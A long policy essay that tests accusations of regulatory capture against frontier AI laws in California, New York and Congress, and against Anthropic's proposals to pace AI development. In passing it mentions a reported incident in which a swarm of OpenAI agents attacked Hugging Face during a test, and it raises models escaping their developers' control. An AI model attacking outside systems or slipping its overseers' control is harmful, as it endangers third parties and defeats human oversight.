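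Research on cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs, shows how easy it is to wrongly infer capture from a rule's survival. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the federal dust limit once they had complied with it. He presumed that they valued the limit because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss replied that a rule may also survive because Congress finds any change difficult, nobody gets around to changing it, or the public supports it.

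The largest frontier AI developers were already publishing safety policies before any law required them to. They may be comfortable with California's SB 53 because they expect it to burden their rivals, or equally because it adds little to what they already do and they would rather argue about something else.

Motive is also weak evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and would increasingly take the railroads' side as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested observer's prediction and contains no evidence of what the commission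 did. Similarly, a leaked memo in which an AI executive welcomed a bill because it would hurt competitors would help establish intent but would not show that the company had changed the bill.

In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same volume, Carpenter gives several other reasons why a decision may match an industry's wishes. Legislators may be representing constituents who work in the industry. An agency may have sound reasons to weigh some firms' characteristics more heavily, for example if a company with a long safety record needs less checking. Or the industry and the public may want the same thing.

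The Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate airlines, is the most famous case and probably comes closest to meeting the three requirements, according to Carpenter and Moss. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official blamed how the board used its discretion and said that regulatory agencies had generally favored the firms they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss still consider the evidence incomplete on whether the airlines' actions caused the board's policy.

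Researchers cannot randomly assign lobbying to legislatures, so the best available evidence of influence is usually a documented sequence of events. Suppose a senator's notes show that she had decided to require audits, a company then asked her to drop them, and the next draft omitted them. That would be good evidence that the company influenced her, particularly if she had received no other objection. The revised draft alone would be poor evidence, because she might have changed her mind over the cost or lost a vote she needed. Comparing states can also help. If a provision disappeared only where companies campaigned against it, it would be more likely that they contributed to its removal.

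### Lobbying, consultation, bribery and error

Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials, and capture requires that the attempt made a difference. Coglianese observes that lobbying is visible while influence is not, because measuring influence means comparing what officials did with what they would have done otherwise. OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom is evidence that the company lobbied on SB 53, but not that the letter changed the law.

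Officials often need to ask companies for help, since a firm may be the only one that knows how its product works or what a rule would cost. Such consultation can improve a law and bias it at the same time. *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, a theoretical paper, models an industry that can shift an official's preferences in two ways. One produces only capture, while the other also gives the official information that improves the rule. The paper concludes that making the official immune to capture is not generally best, because the industry supplies information partly to gain influence. This conclusion depends on the information being useful and would not excuse a company that supplied misleading evidence.

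Bribery is neither necessary nor sufficient for capture. An inspector who takes $500 to approve one laboratory is corrupt, but the bribe hardly changes regulation as a whole. And a legislature can yield to an industry without anyone breaking the law. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews economic models that cover, among other things, regulators who move to and from jobs in industry, lobbying by supplying information, coercive pressure, and influence over committees.

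In an influential model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a legislature relies on an agency to learn things a firm knows, such as its true costs. The firm may reward the agency for keeping quiet, which works only because the legislature cannot check for itself. On this account, better-informed legislators would be harder to deceive, whatever the firm offered the agency.

Bad rules can also arise without any influence. Coglianese lists laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence, any of which can produce a policy that favors one group over another. After a disaster, people tend to infer capture from the failure of regulation, but a regulator may have left a rule unenforced out of laziness.

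### Legislatures and agencies

The definition applies to both legislatures and agencies, but capture is easier to identify in an agency because its statute provides a benchmark. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested treating the purpose of a validly enacted statute as one measure of the public interest. Capture would then mean that industry pressure had moved an agency away from that purpose. Courts already compare agency decisions with statutes, but Carpenter did not think they were well suited to deciding whether industry influence amounted to capture.

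This benchmark doesn't help when the question is whether the statute itself was captured. If companies shaped the purpose of SB 53, an official who faithfully carried out that purpose would be extending their influence. Carpenter and Moss also think that weakening a rule through elected representatives is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency, since voters can remove the representatives. But once a legislature has written a statute that favors an industry, an agency can do little to correct it.

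Frontier AI law presents the harder version of the problem, because the accusations mostly concern what legislators wrote or left out.

### Four cases

**A firm proposes a rule that serves the public.** Suppose a developer drafts a bill requiring every company to report within three days when a model escapes its control, and the legislature passes it unchanged. If the reports help the government prevent harm, this is not capture, because policy did not move away from the public interest, even if the developer wrote the whole bill and hoped for good publicity.

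The answer depends on what the legislature would probably have done without the proposal. A useful rule can still be a step backward if it displaces a better one.

Suppose a developer honestly believes that its test detects whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. It persuades the legislature to accept the test as sufficient, but the test misses dangerous models. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this is a mistake rather than capture because the firm did not knowingly push the law away from the public interest, but it probably is capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, since industry influence produced a harmful outcome.

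Financial regulation before the 2008 crisis raises the same difficulty. An interview in ProMarket about influence through shared ideas suggested that many regulators probably believed deregulation was right. Wall Street may have argued its case well, or regulators may have assumed that such successful people must be correct. Carpenter and Moss would count the second as capture only if firms had deliberately encouraged that assumption for their own benefit and the public had suffered.

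If a firm's advice leads legislators to adopt a bad test, it seems clearest to call the result an industry-caused error. Whether or not the firm was honest, the public is equally unprotected and legislators need an independent second opinion, but a dishonest firm may also deserve punishment. Sincerity is hard to judge because people easily come to believe what benefits them. The most useful evidence would be internal test results that the firm did not share with legislators.

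**A firm supports a weak rule to prevent a stronger one.** This charge is the most relevant to the transparency laws. If true, it would be corrosive capture, usually of the weak kind. To prove it, critics must show that the stronger rule would have served the public better, that it could realistically have become law, and that the firm's support for the weaker rule helped to stop it.

Whether an industry has gained from influencing a rule depends on what the rule is compared with. In Coglianese's example, an industry persuades a regulator to impose costs of a few billion dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the stricter rule but worse off than under no rule.

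Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, the stronger California bill, when Anthropic published its proposal, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been a narrower law or none. The companies that opposed SB 1047 are more likely to have blocked a stronger rule, but Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto, and critics would need evidence that the companies' opposition influenced him. New York provides a clearer comparison because both houses had already passed the stronger bill when Governor Hochul insisted on amendments. The central evidence there would be what companies asked her for and whether she would have wanted the changes anyway.

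**A firm gains from a rule it opposed.** Had Newsom signed SB 1047, the cost of outside audits might have driven some start-ups out of the market and left Google with fewer competitors. That would not have been capture by Google, because Google opposed the bill.

The firm's later conduct could change the verdict. A company that had opposed a rule might discover that the rule kept rivals out, and then lobby to preserve it after safety officials had concluded that it did no good. At that point the company would be acting to keep policy away from the public interest. Viscusi's account of cotton dust does not show this, because the large firms had only stopped asking for changes.

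### Whose public interest?

The hardest part of the definition is its first requirement, because people disagree about what AI law should achieve. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible standards, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the results of cost-benefit analysis, but do not choose between them. They ask only that anyone alleging capture state a standard and defend it, so that others can challenge it.

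Neither standard works well for frontier AI. Voters have had little time to make repeated choices, since the first state law on the subject dates from 2025. A cost-benefit calculation would have to include the probability that a model will contribute to mass deaths, and experts differ enormously on it. The 17 people Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals that would serve the public. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the other goals included innovation, privacy, competitiveness and community empowerment, and some of these conflict.

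Whether a change to a law looks like capture can depend on the standard used to judge it. New York's amendment of the RAISE Act dropped the ban on dangerous releases, which people who think catastrophe is likely will see as a serious loss to the public. Those who think catastrophe is remote and value cheap, widely available AI will see an improvement, and may think the remaining paperwork is what really favors large firms. Coglianese finds the same division in regulation generally, where the left sees capture in weak laws and the right sees it in strict laws that burden small businesses.

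Measuring only how much companies influence each law, without considering the public interest, would be easier, but it would not distinguish the helpful incident-reporting bill from the deliberately weakened one, since a company shaped both.

It is better to judge each provision by several standards. A clause excusing established developers from penalties for lying about their safety tests would be bad for people worried about catastrophe, people who want more competition, and people who care mainly about transparency, so a finding that it harmed the public would not depend on which group was right. Where the standards conflict, as they do on release bans, the conclusion has to be conditional: the amendment harmed the public if the risk of catastrophe is as high as its critics believe.

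A critic can also judge a law by its stated aims, for example by asking whether SB 53 does what it sets out to do about catastrophic risk. This avoids some of the disagreement, but it gives companies the benefit of the doubt on whether catastrophic risk was the right subject. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would lead regulation to overemphasize certain goals at the expense of others, and a test based on the law's own aims cannot detect that.

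### Accusations of capture

People who allege capture have interests too. For *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked interest groups that had taken part in writing 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents whether they considered the process captured. She gave every group the same definition, but groups involved in the same rule still disagreed. Those that had achieved less of what they wanted were more likely to say that capture had occurred.

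Yackee suggests that some groups may use the label strategically, to discredit a rule they dislike. Her results are consistent with this, but also with sincere resentment among groups that lost. The results do not show that the losers were wrong, since a group that lost to a captured agency would also report capture. But participants in the same process disagreed, so one group's opinion is weak evidence of what happened.

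Accusations of capture are common in debates over AI. Wei and colleagues question whether some of them are sincere, particularly when companies make them in ways that seem to serve their own interests. They also advise against declaring policy captured while legislators are still debating it. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured in early 2024, before any of the frontier AI statutes existed.

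Predictions of capture can also support an argument against legislating at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He gives this as one reason to rely on general law, such as liability for causing harm, instead of new AI statutes. His argument is mainly a forecast from incentives, which a legislature can reasonably consider before acting, but which cannot establish that a particular statute is captured. It also has an awkward implication, because companies strong enough to shape a statute may be strong enough to prevent one that the public needs.

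### A checklist for judging a law

These questions apply to any company and to any provision:

1. **Standard:** What would this provision have to do to serve the public, and would people with other goals for AI law agree?
2. **Alternative:** What would probably have happened without the company's involvement: a stronger law, a weaker one, the same one or none?
3. **Shift:** Is the provision worse for the public than that alternative, and better for the company?
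4. **Action:** What did the company do, and do drafts, letters, meetings or testimony connect it to the change?
5. **Intent:** Is there evidence that the company knew the change would harm the public, or did it sincerely believe otherwise?
6. **Other causes:** Could shared interests, an official's own views, other groups' pressure or plain error explain the result as well?
7. **Degree and direction:** Is the public still better off with the law than without it, and does the distortion weaken the rules or keep rivals out?

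A claim of capture needs solid answers to the first six questions. If the evidence shows only that a company wanted a provision and got it, the most anyone can fairly claim is that the provision is consistent with capture.

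## Whether the laws protect established developers from new rivals

An established developer might welcome a law that costs it money if the law costs its rivals more. Officials, investors and commentators have accused Anthropic in particular of wanting frontier AI laws for this reason. Their argument has four premises:

1. Complying with the laws costs about the same however large the developer is, which makes it what economists call a fixed cost.
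2. New rivals have to pay it too.
3. The cost is high enough to keep some of them out of the market.
4. The established developers wanted this result and worked to get it.

If the first three are true, the laws entrench established firms. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that is capture only if the companies also sought it and the public is worse off as a result.

### How a firm can profit from a costly rule

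Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if every competitor survives. The firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it cut its prices to drive competitors out and hoped to recover the losses later.

Suppose a large firm has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and its small rivals charge the same. A new rule costs the rivals $3 a month for each subscriber and the large firm $1. The rivals raise their price by $2 and absorb the rest. If the large firm also raises its price to $22 and keeps its customers, it earns $1 more per subscriber, or $10 million more a month. In general, a firm gains from a rule that lets it raise its price by more than the rule adds to its average cost.

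Oliver Williamson described a real dispute of this kind in 1968. A small coal operator alleged that large, mechanized mining companies had agreed with the miners' union on high industry-wide wages that mines relying on manual labor could not afford.

Unlike in the subscription example, most duties in the frontier AI laws do not raise the cost of serving one more customer. A safety framework, for example, costs about as much to write for a thousand customers as for a hundred million, so requiring one gives small rivals little reason to raise their prices. The requirement can still help an incumbent by deterring a potential rival from entering the market.

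Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on federal regulation, explained in 1983 how such a rule can attract enough support to pass. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because they could sell illegally while legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also enriched the bootleggers.

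"Bootleggers and Baptists" is a way of sorting coalitions, and nobody has tested it systematically. It suggests looking at the form of a rule, and doesn't imply that the Baptists were insincere or wrong about alcohol. A heavy tax on Sunday sales might have reduced drinking as much as a ban, but the money would have gone to the state instead of the bootleggers. If a legislature could have reduced a risk in several ways and chose the one that suited incumbents best, that choice deserves an explanation.

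In AI, safety researchers would be the Baptists and the largest developers the bootleggers. The same investors sometimes support both. A column in Townhall, a conservative outlet, notes that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also funds AI safety advocacy. But Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so he may have invested in the company because of his views on safety. The pattern also fits the opponents of regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, and so did founders of small start-ups, who were more sympathetic opponents than Google.

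### What compliance might cost

Much of the cost of complying is probably fixed, because a developer writes one framework for the whole company and one report for each new model, whatever it earns from them. There is similar evidence from financial auditing. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported on audit fees after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their financial controls. It found that the smallest companies that had complied paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents.

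According to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!*, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that a company as large as Facebook had the resources to comply with more rules, while a smaller company just getting started might find it harder.

Estimates of what the frontier AI laws cost developers are much harder to find. The fiscal analyses by California's legislative committees cover a bill's cost to the state, and there seems to be no official estimate of developers' costs under SB 53. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its AI Act would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. That estimate was for products such as hiring software, so it is a poor guide to the cost of assessing a frontier model.

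Suppose, then, that the heavier duties cost a developer $10 million a year. The figure is hypothetical, but it shows how the burden varies with size:

| Developer | Annual revenue | Heavier duties in California and New York? | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $60 million | No | Would be 17%, but the start-up does not pay it |
| Challenger just above the threshold | $500 million | Yes | 2% |
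| Established leader | $47 billion | Yes | About 0.02% |

As a share of revenue, the challenger's burden is almost 100 times the leader's. The start-up avoids the heavier duties, although in California it would still have to publish a report on each frontier model and report serious incidents. The second premise is therefore mostly false for young companies but true for mid-sized challengers, which may be the rivals that worry an incumbent most.

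The result is different under the federal bill, H.R. 9925, because it counts three years of revenue and spending. A developer that barely qualifies as "large" might have earned only $50 million over that period, and $30 million in compliance costs would equal 60 percent of that revenue. But it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and the compliance costs would be only 3 percent of that. Spending is the better comparison for a young AI company, since such companies usually rely on investors' money for years before their revenue covers their spending.

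This is also the best reply to the third premise. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been rising about 2.4-fold a year, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A company that can raise that much is unlikely to give up because of another $10 million a year in costs.

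Even reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40 percent of that during training, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, assumed here to cost $2 each. A company that can't afford such a run has no duties under these laws.

### Where the exemptions might fail

The calculation is reassuring only if the law costs about $10 million a year, and outside evaluation could cost far more. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $47 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $500 million. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, and the work may go well beyond what a legislature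 would require. But if regulators came to treat it as the standard of care, the third premise would look much stronger.

A shortage of auditors could also turn a modest cost into a barrier. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X compares the risk to a country in which only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A company with $5 billion in revenue can keep an auditor on retainer and wait, while a smaller one may run out of money. California and New York do not require audits, so for now the problem could arise only in Illinois. H.R. 9925 would extend the risk nationwide. Its sponsors seem to have anticipated this, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office review the market for assessors every year, though the review would not itself end a shortage.

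Developers of open-weight models face a different difficulty. They publish the trained model itself for anyone to download, run and modify. After that, they cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it if something goes wrong. A disclosure law imposes few extra requirements on them, but a law that let an agency block releases on safety grounds could burden them much more heavily. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* describes restrictions on such models as the first pillar of Anthropic's safety plans.

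The open-weight rivals are often large. Townhall names Meta as the competitor most exposed, and Meta earns far more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Others are Chinese, and American officials would struggle to enforce a state disclosure law against a developer in Beijing. A strict American law could therefore help Chinese developers instead of protecting established American ones, unless Congress also restricted the use of Chinese models in the United States.

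The thresholds may also cover more companies over time, even if they stay the same. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, the $140 million training run would cost about $24 million after five years, and many more developers could pass 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature has to enact them. The revenue threshold protects young companies better, because cheaper chips alone don't push a firm past $500 million in revenue.

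A legislature could deliberately lower the computing threshold. The conservative site Hot Air claims that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. Even if that is correct, the framework on which Anthropic based its bill also has a financial test, set at $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending. A lower computing threshold would cover large companies with smaller models, but no start-up below both financial thresholds. If Congress kept the lower computing threshold and dropped the financial test, the law would cover many more firms.

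### European evidence on privacy law

The best evidence that a compliance burden can reduce competition in technology comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law enforced since May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics tools, that more than 27,000 websites used before and after enforcement began. Within a week, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest providers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated on a standard index, with most of the increase due to Google and Facebook gaining share.

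Both effects had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising services, which regulators were watching most closely. A separate study by Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites until six months after the law took effect. It found that every provider lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share.

Two other studies looked at entry and investment:

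- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Because the law affected apps all over the world, the study relies heavily on timing and could have picked up other changes in the app store.
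- Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after the law. European companies had fewer funding rounds and raised less money in each. An early draft put the fall in the number of weekly deals at 17.6 percent. American companies provide a comparison group, which makes this design stronger, but the study covers only the short run.

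These studies show that even a law aimed partly at the largest technology companies can strengthen them, at least for a while. The findings about new companies entering the market probably apply least to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, even a solo app developer, while the state AI laws cover only companies that have trained a very large model. The GDPR also restricts what companies can do with data, and transparency rules restrict companies much less.

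The effect on market share seems more relevant. Websites dropped small providers, whether or not those providers could afford to comply, because they did not want to be responsible for a provider's violation. A bank or hospital choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a company with a published framework and a clean audit to a start-up that the law exempts from both. The start-up might then have to comply voluntarily to win the contract, despite its exemption.

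### Meat inspection in 1906

Federal meat inspection shows that a law can favor large firms and still benefit the public. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's slaughterhouses, and federal investigators confirmed enough of his account to alarm Congress. The resulting law required federal inspection of meat sold across state lines and set sanitary standards for the plants that produced it.

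The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest meatpackers favored regulation, especially where it fell mainly on their many small competitors. The big companies already had some federal inspection, partly to reassure European governments that had banned American pork, but many smaller plants had none. Rebuilding floors, drains and ventilation also cost more per animal in a small plant than in a large one.

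But the law was not simply what the large packers wanted. They fought hard against Senator Albert Beveridge's version of the bill, which would have charged them an inspection fee for each animal and required dates on canned meat. They got both provisions removed, and taxpayers paid for the inspectors instead, up to $3 million a year.

Consumers probably still gained, because inspectors could now condemn diseased carcasses and require cleaner plants, though records of illness from the time are too poor to measure the improvement. The packers' support for inspection seems to have left the public better off than no law would have, but their lobbying to weaken Beveridge's bill kept dates off cans and made taxpayers pay for inspecting a profitable industry. Carpenter and Moss would probably call this weak capture at most.

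Meat plants that sold only within their own state were exempt from the federal law, much as small developers are exempt from the heavier AI duties. This spared small firms the cost but left their customers without federal inspection, and Congress did not close the gap until 1967. Exempting small AI developers leaves the public protected only if their models are less dangerous. That assumption is reasonable while capability depends on spending, but weak if a cheap model can do what an expensive one did two years earlier.

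### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture in AI concerns the fourth premise, that companies sought to entrench themselves. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

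Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a longer reply a week later. He argued that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but he is a partner at a firm that he said had invested in the company (Fortune, 2025). Sacks came from venture capital himself, which is some reason to discount his concern for start-ups as well.

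Sacks overstated Anthropic's responsibility for state laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with only qualified support from Anthropic, and New York's passed the original RAISE Act before the company published its transparency proposal. Clark had publicly worried that the New York bill could put smaller companies at risk.

The exemptions are the strongest evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted to hurt start-ups, because a company that wanted the law to keep newcomers out of the market would be unlikely to propose exempting them. OpenAI has also asked for a narrow law. Amuse on X quotes a September 2026 statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that a federal framework should target "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems.

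This is not conclusive, for two reasons. An exemption for small firms makes a bill much easier to pass, so even a company with selfish aims might propose one. The exemption also does not protect challengers with revenue between $500 million and a few billion dollars, which are better placed than a start-up to take Anthropic's customers. Supporting the charge against Anthropic or OpenAI would require evidence that the company pressed for a duty because those challengers would struggle with it, and Sacks's post contained none.

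### The cartel objection to pacing

A more serious version of the charge followed Amodei's proposals to slow AI development, which go much further than transparency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei argued that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and could outrun efforts to control them. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states.

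American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and agreeing to slow the development of better products could count as that. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement among AI companies only to slow down risks being treated as automatically illegal. An agreement to share safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

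In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that as a defense. Under this precedent, AI companies could not expect to save a pacing agreement by showing that it made the public safer.

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes, he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions." Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver, and reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. The footnote is more tentative than Miller's description, since it lists government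 mediation as an alternative to a waiver.

The reaction was hostile on both the left and the right:

- Sacks, who had by then left the White House, wrote: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Townhall quotes him in a column that its author says Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote almost entirely.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.
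- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow and that the industry should not police itself.

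The economic logic of the objection is sound. Frontier developers compete largely by spending heavily on the next model. If they all slowed down together, each would save money without losing customers to the others, which is the benefit a cartel offers its members. Amodei defends coordinated pacing on much the same grounds, writing that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

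But useful agreements can also restrict output and raise profits. Fishing fleets that accept a catch limit may earn more, yet without a limit each boat has a reason to keep fishing until the stock collapses. If rapid AI development threatens people outside the companies, a firm that slows down alone loses business without removing the danger, and only a common limit would work. So whether the public would also gain from pacing depends on how large the risk is.

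Anthropic sought antitrust guidance before it gained its commercial lead. In 2023, when it was much smaller than OpenAI, it asked federal regulators to clarify how AI companies could lawfully cooperate on safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, Felstead (2025) surveyed reforms, including legal safe harbors, that would allow such cooperation while preserving the core of competition law. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

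Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by asking Congress to impose the limit. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that railroads had not broken the antitrust laws by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers, because antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning the government. According to The American Conservative, the September essay calls regulation covering every American frontier developer the most effective way to pace development. Stigler expected an industry that could not enforce its own restraints to ask the state to enforce them.

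*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves and have a government agency control the pace of development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes these last two measures. A company would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. The agency could block the training or release of models that passed a capability threshold without matching safety measures.

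The waiting period does not obviously favor incumbents. It would bind the company with the most capable model first, while competitors below the frontier kept working and narrowed the gap. Critics disagree about how this would help Anthropic. Karpf objects that Anthropic is proposing the rules while it leads, whereas posts quoted by Hot Air claim that it has fallen behind and wants its rivals to wait. Either could be true at a given moment, but the same rule is unlikely to both keep a leader ahead and help a laggard catch up.

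The agency's power to block models is more worrying for competition. A new developer would need the agency's approval to reach the frontier, just as a new airline once needed approval from the Civil Aeronautics Board. The agency might apply safety standards modeled on the incumbents' methods, or take so long to decide that a newcomer's investors gave up. Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", according to Hot Air. Small companies would lose that protection once they became serious competitors.

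Parts of the November proposal are hard to reconcile with a plan to entrench established developers. Townhall had complained that the September essay said nothing about product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its business grew. The November essay says that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling," as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that supported federal legislation mainly to escape state laws would not ask for a floor.

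Anthropic also says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unless its rivals also slowed down, the delay would put it at a disadvantage, which a company interested only in forming a cartel would avoid. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

The essay's position on state law conflicts with the preemption clause in Anthropic's October draft bill. If the promised revision leaves stricter state laws in force, the revision will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either essay.

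## Whether company-shaped laws demand too little

Most critics of Anthropic's draft federal bill wanted strict rules and thought the company was asking Congress for weak ones. This is the opposite of the complaint that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals. The critics were alleging what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry makes regulation weaker than the public interest requires. They say that a law built on what companies already do changes little and uses up the political will for a stronger one. Such a law, if Congress passes it, may also override stronger state laws.

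### What California gave up between 2024 and 2025

Comparing two California bills by the same senator is a good way to see how much less company-shaped laws demand. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made developers answerable for how dangerous their models were, whereas SB 53 makes them answerable for following their own safety policies and describing them truthfully.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
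|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer sets its own thresholds and safeguards |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes its report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | Developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
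| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fines | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent, where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

A developer that released a model its own tests had shown to be dangerous would probably have broken SB 1047. Under SB 53, the developer breaks the law only if the release departs from its own framework. It can also loosen that framework beforehand, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

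A developer with $47 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes, and one at the $500 million threshold does so about every 17 hours. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its highest first fine would have been about $10 million for the cheapest covered model and $100 million for a run costing $1 billion. Because $100 million is only 0.2 percent of $47 billion, its larger fines would not have made SB 1047 strict for the leading companies. Its ban on dangerous releases, which the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce, mattered more.

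Suppose a developer's framework promises a month of testing before each release, and the delay would cost $50 million in sales. If the company skips the tests and pays SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, it is still $49 million better off. It could lose more if a court counted several violations, customers left, or people who later sued the company cited the finding. SB 53 therefore probably deters large developers more through embarrassment and lawsuits than through fines.

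But SB 53 did more than codify existing practice. Before it took effect, no developer had to tell California about the risks of models it used only internally. The state's general whistleblower law protected employees who reported lawbreaking, but not necessarily those who reported a dangerous model, since such a model may not break any law.

### How firms give a vague duty its meaning

A stronger duty may also achieve little if the companies decide what it means. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

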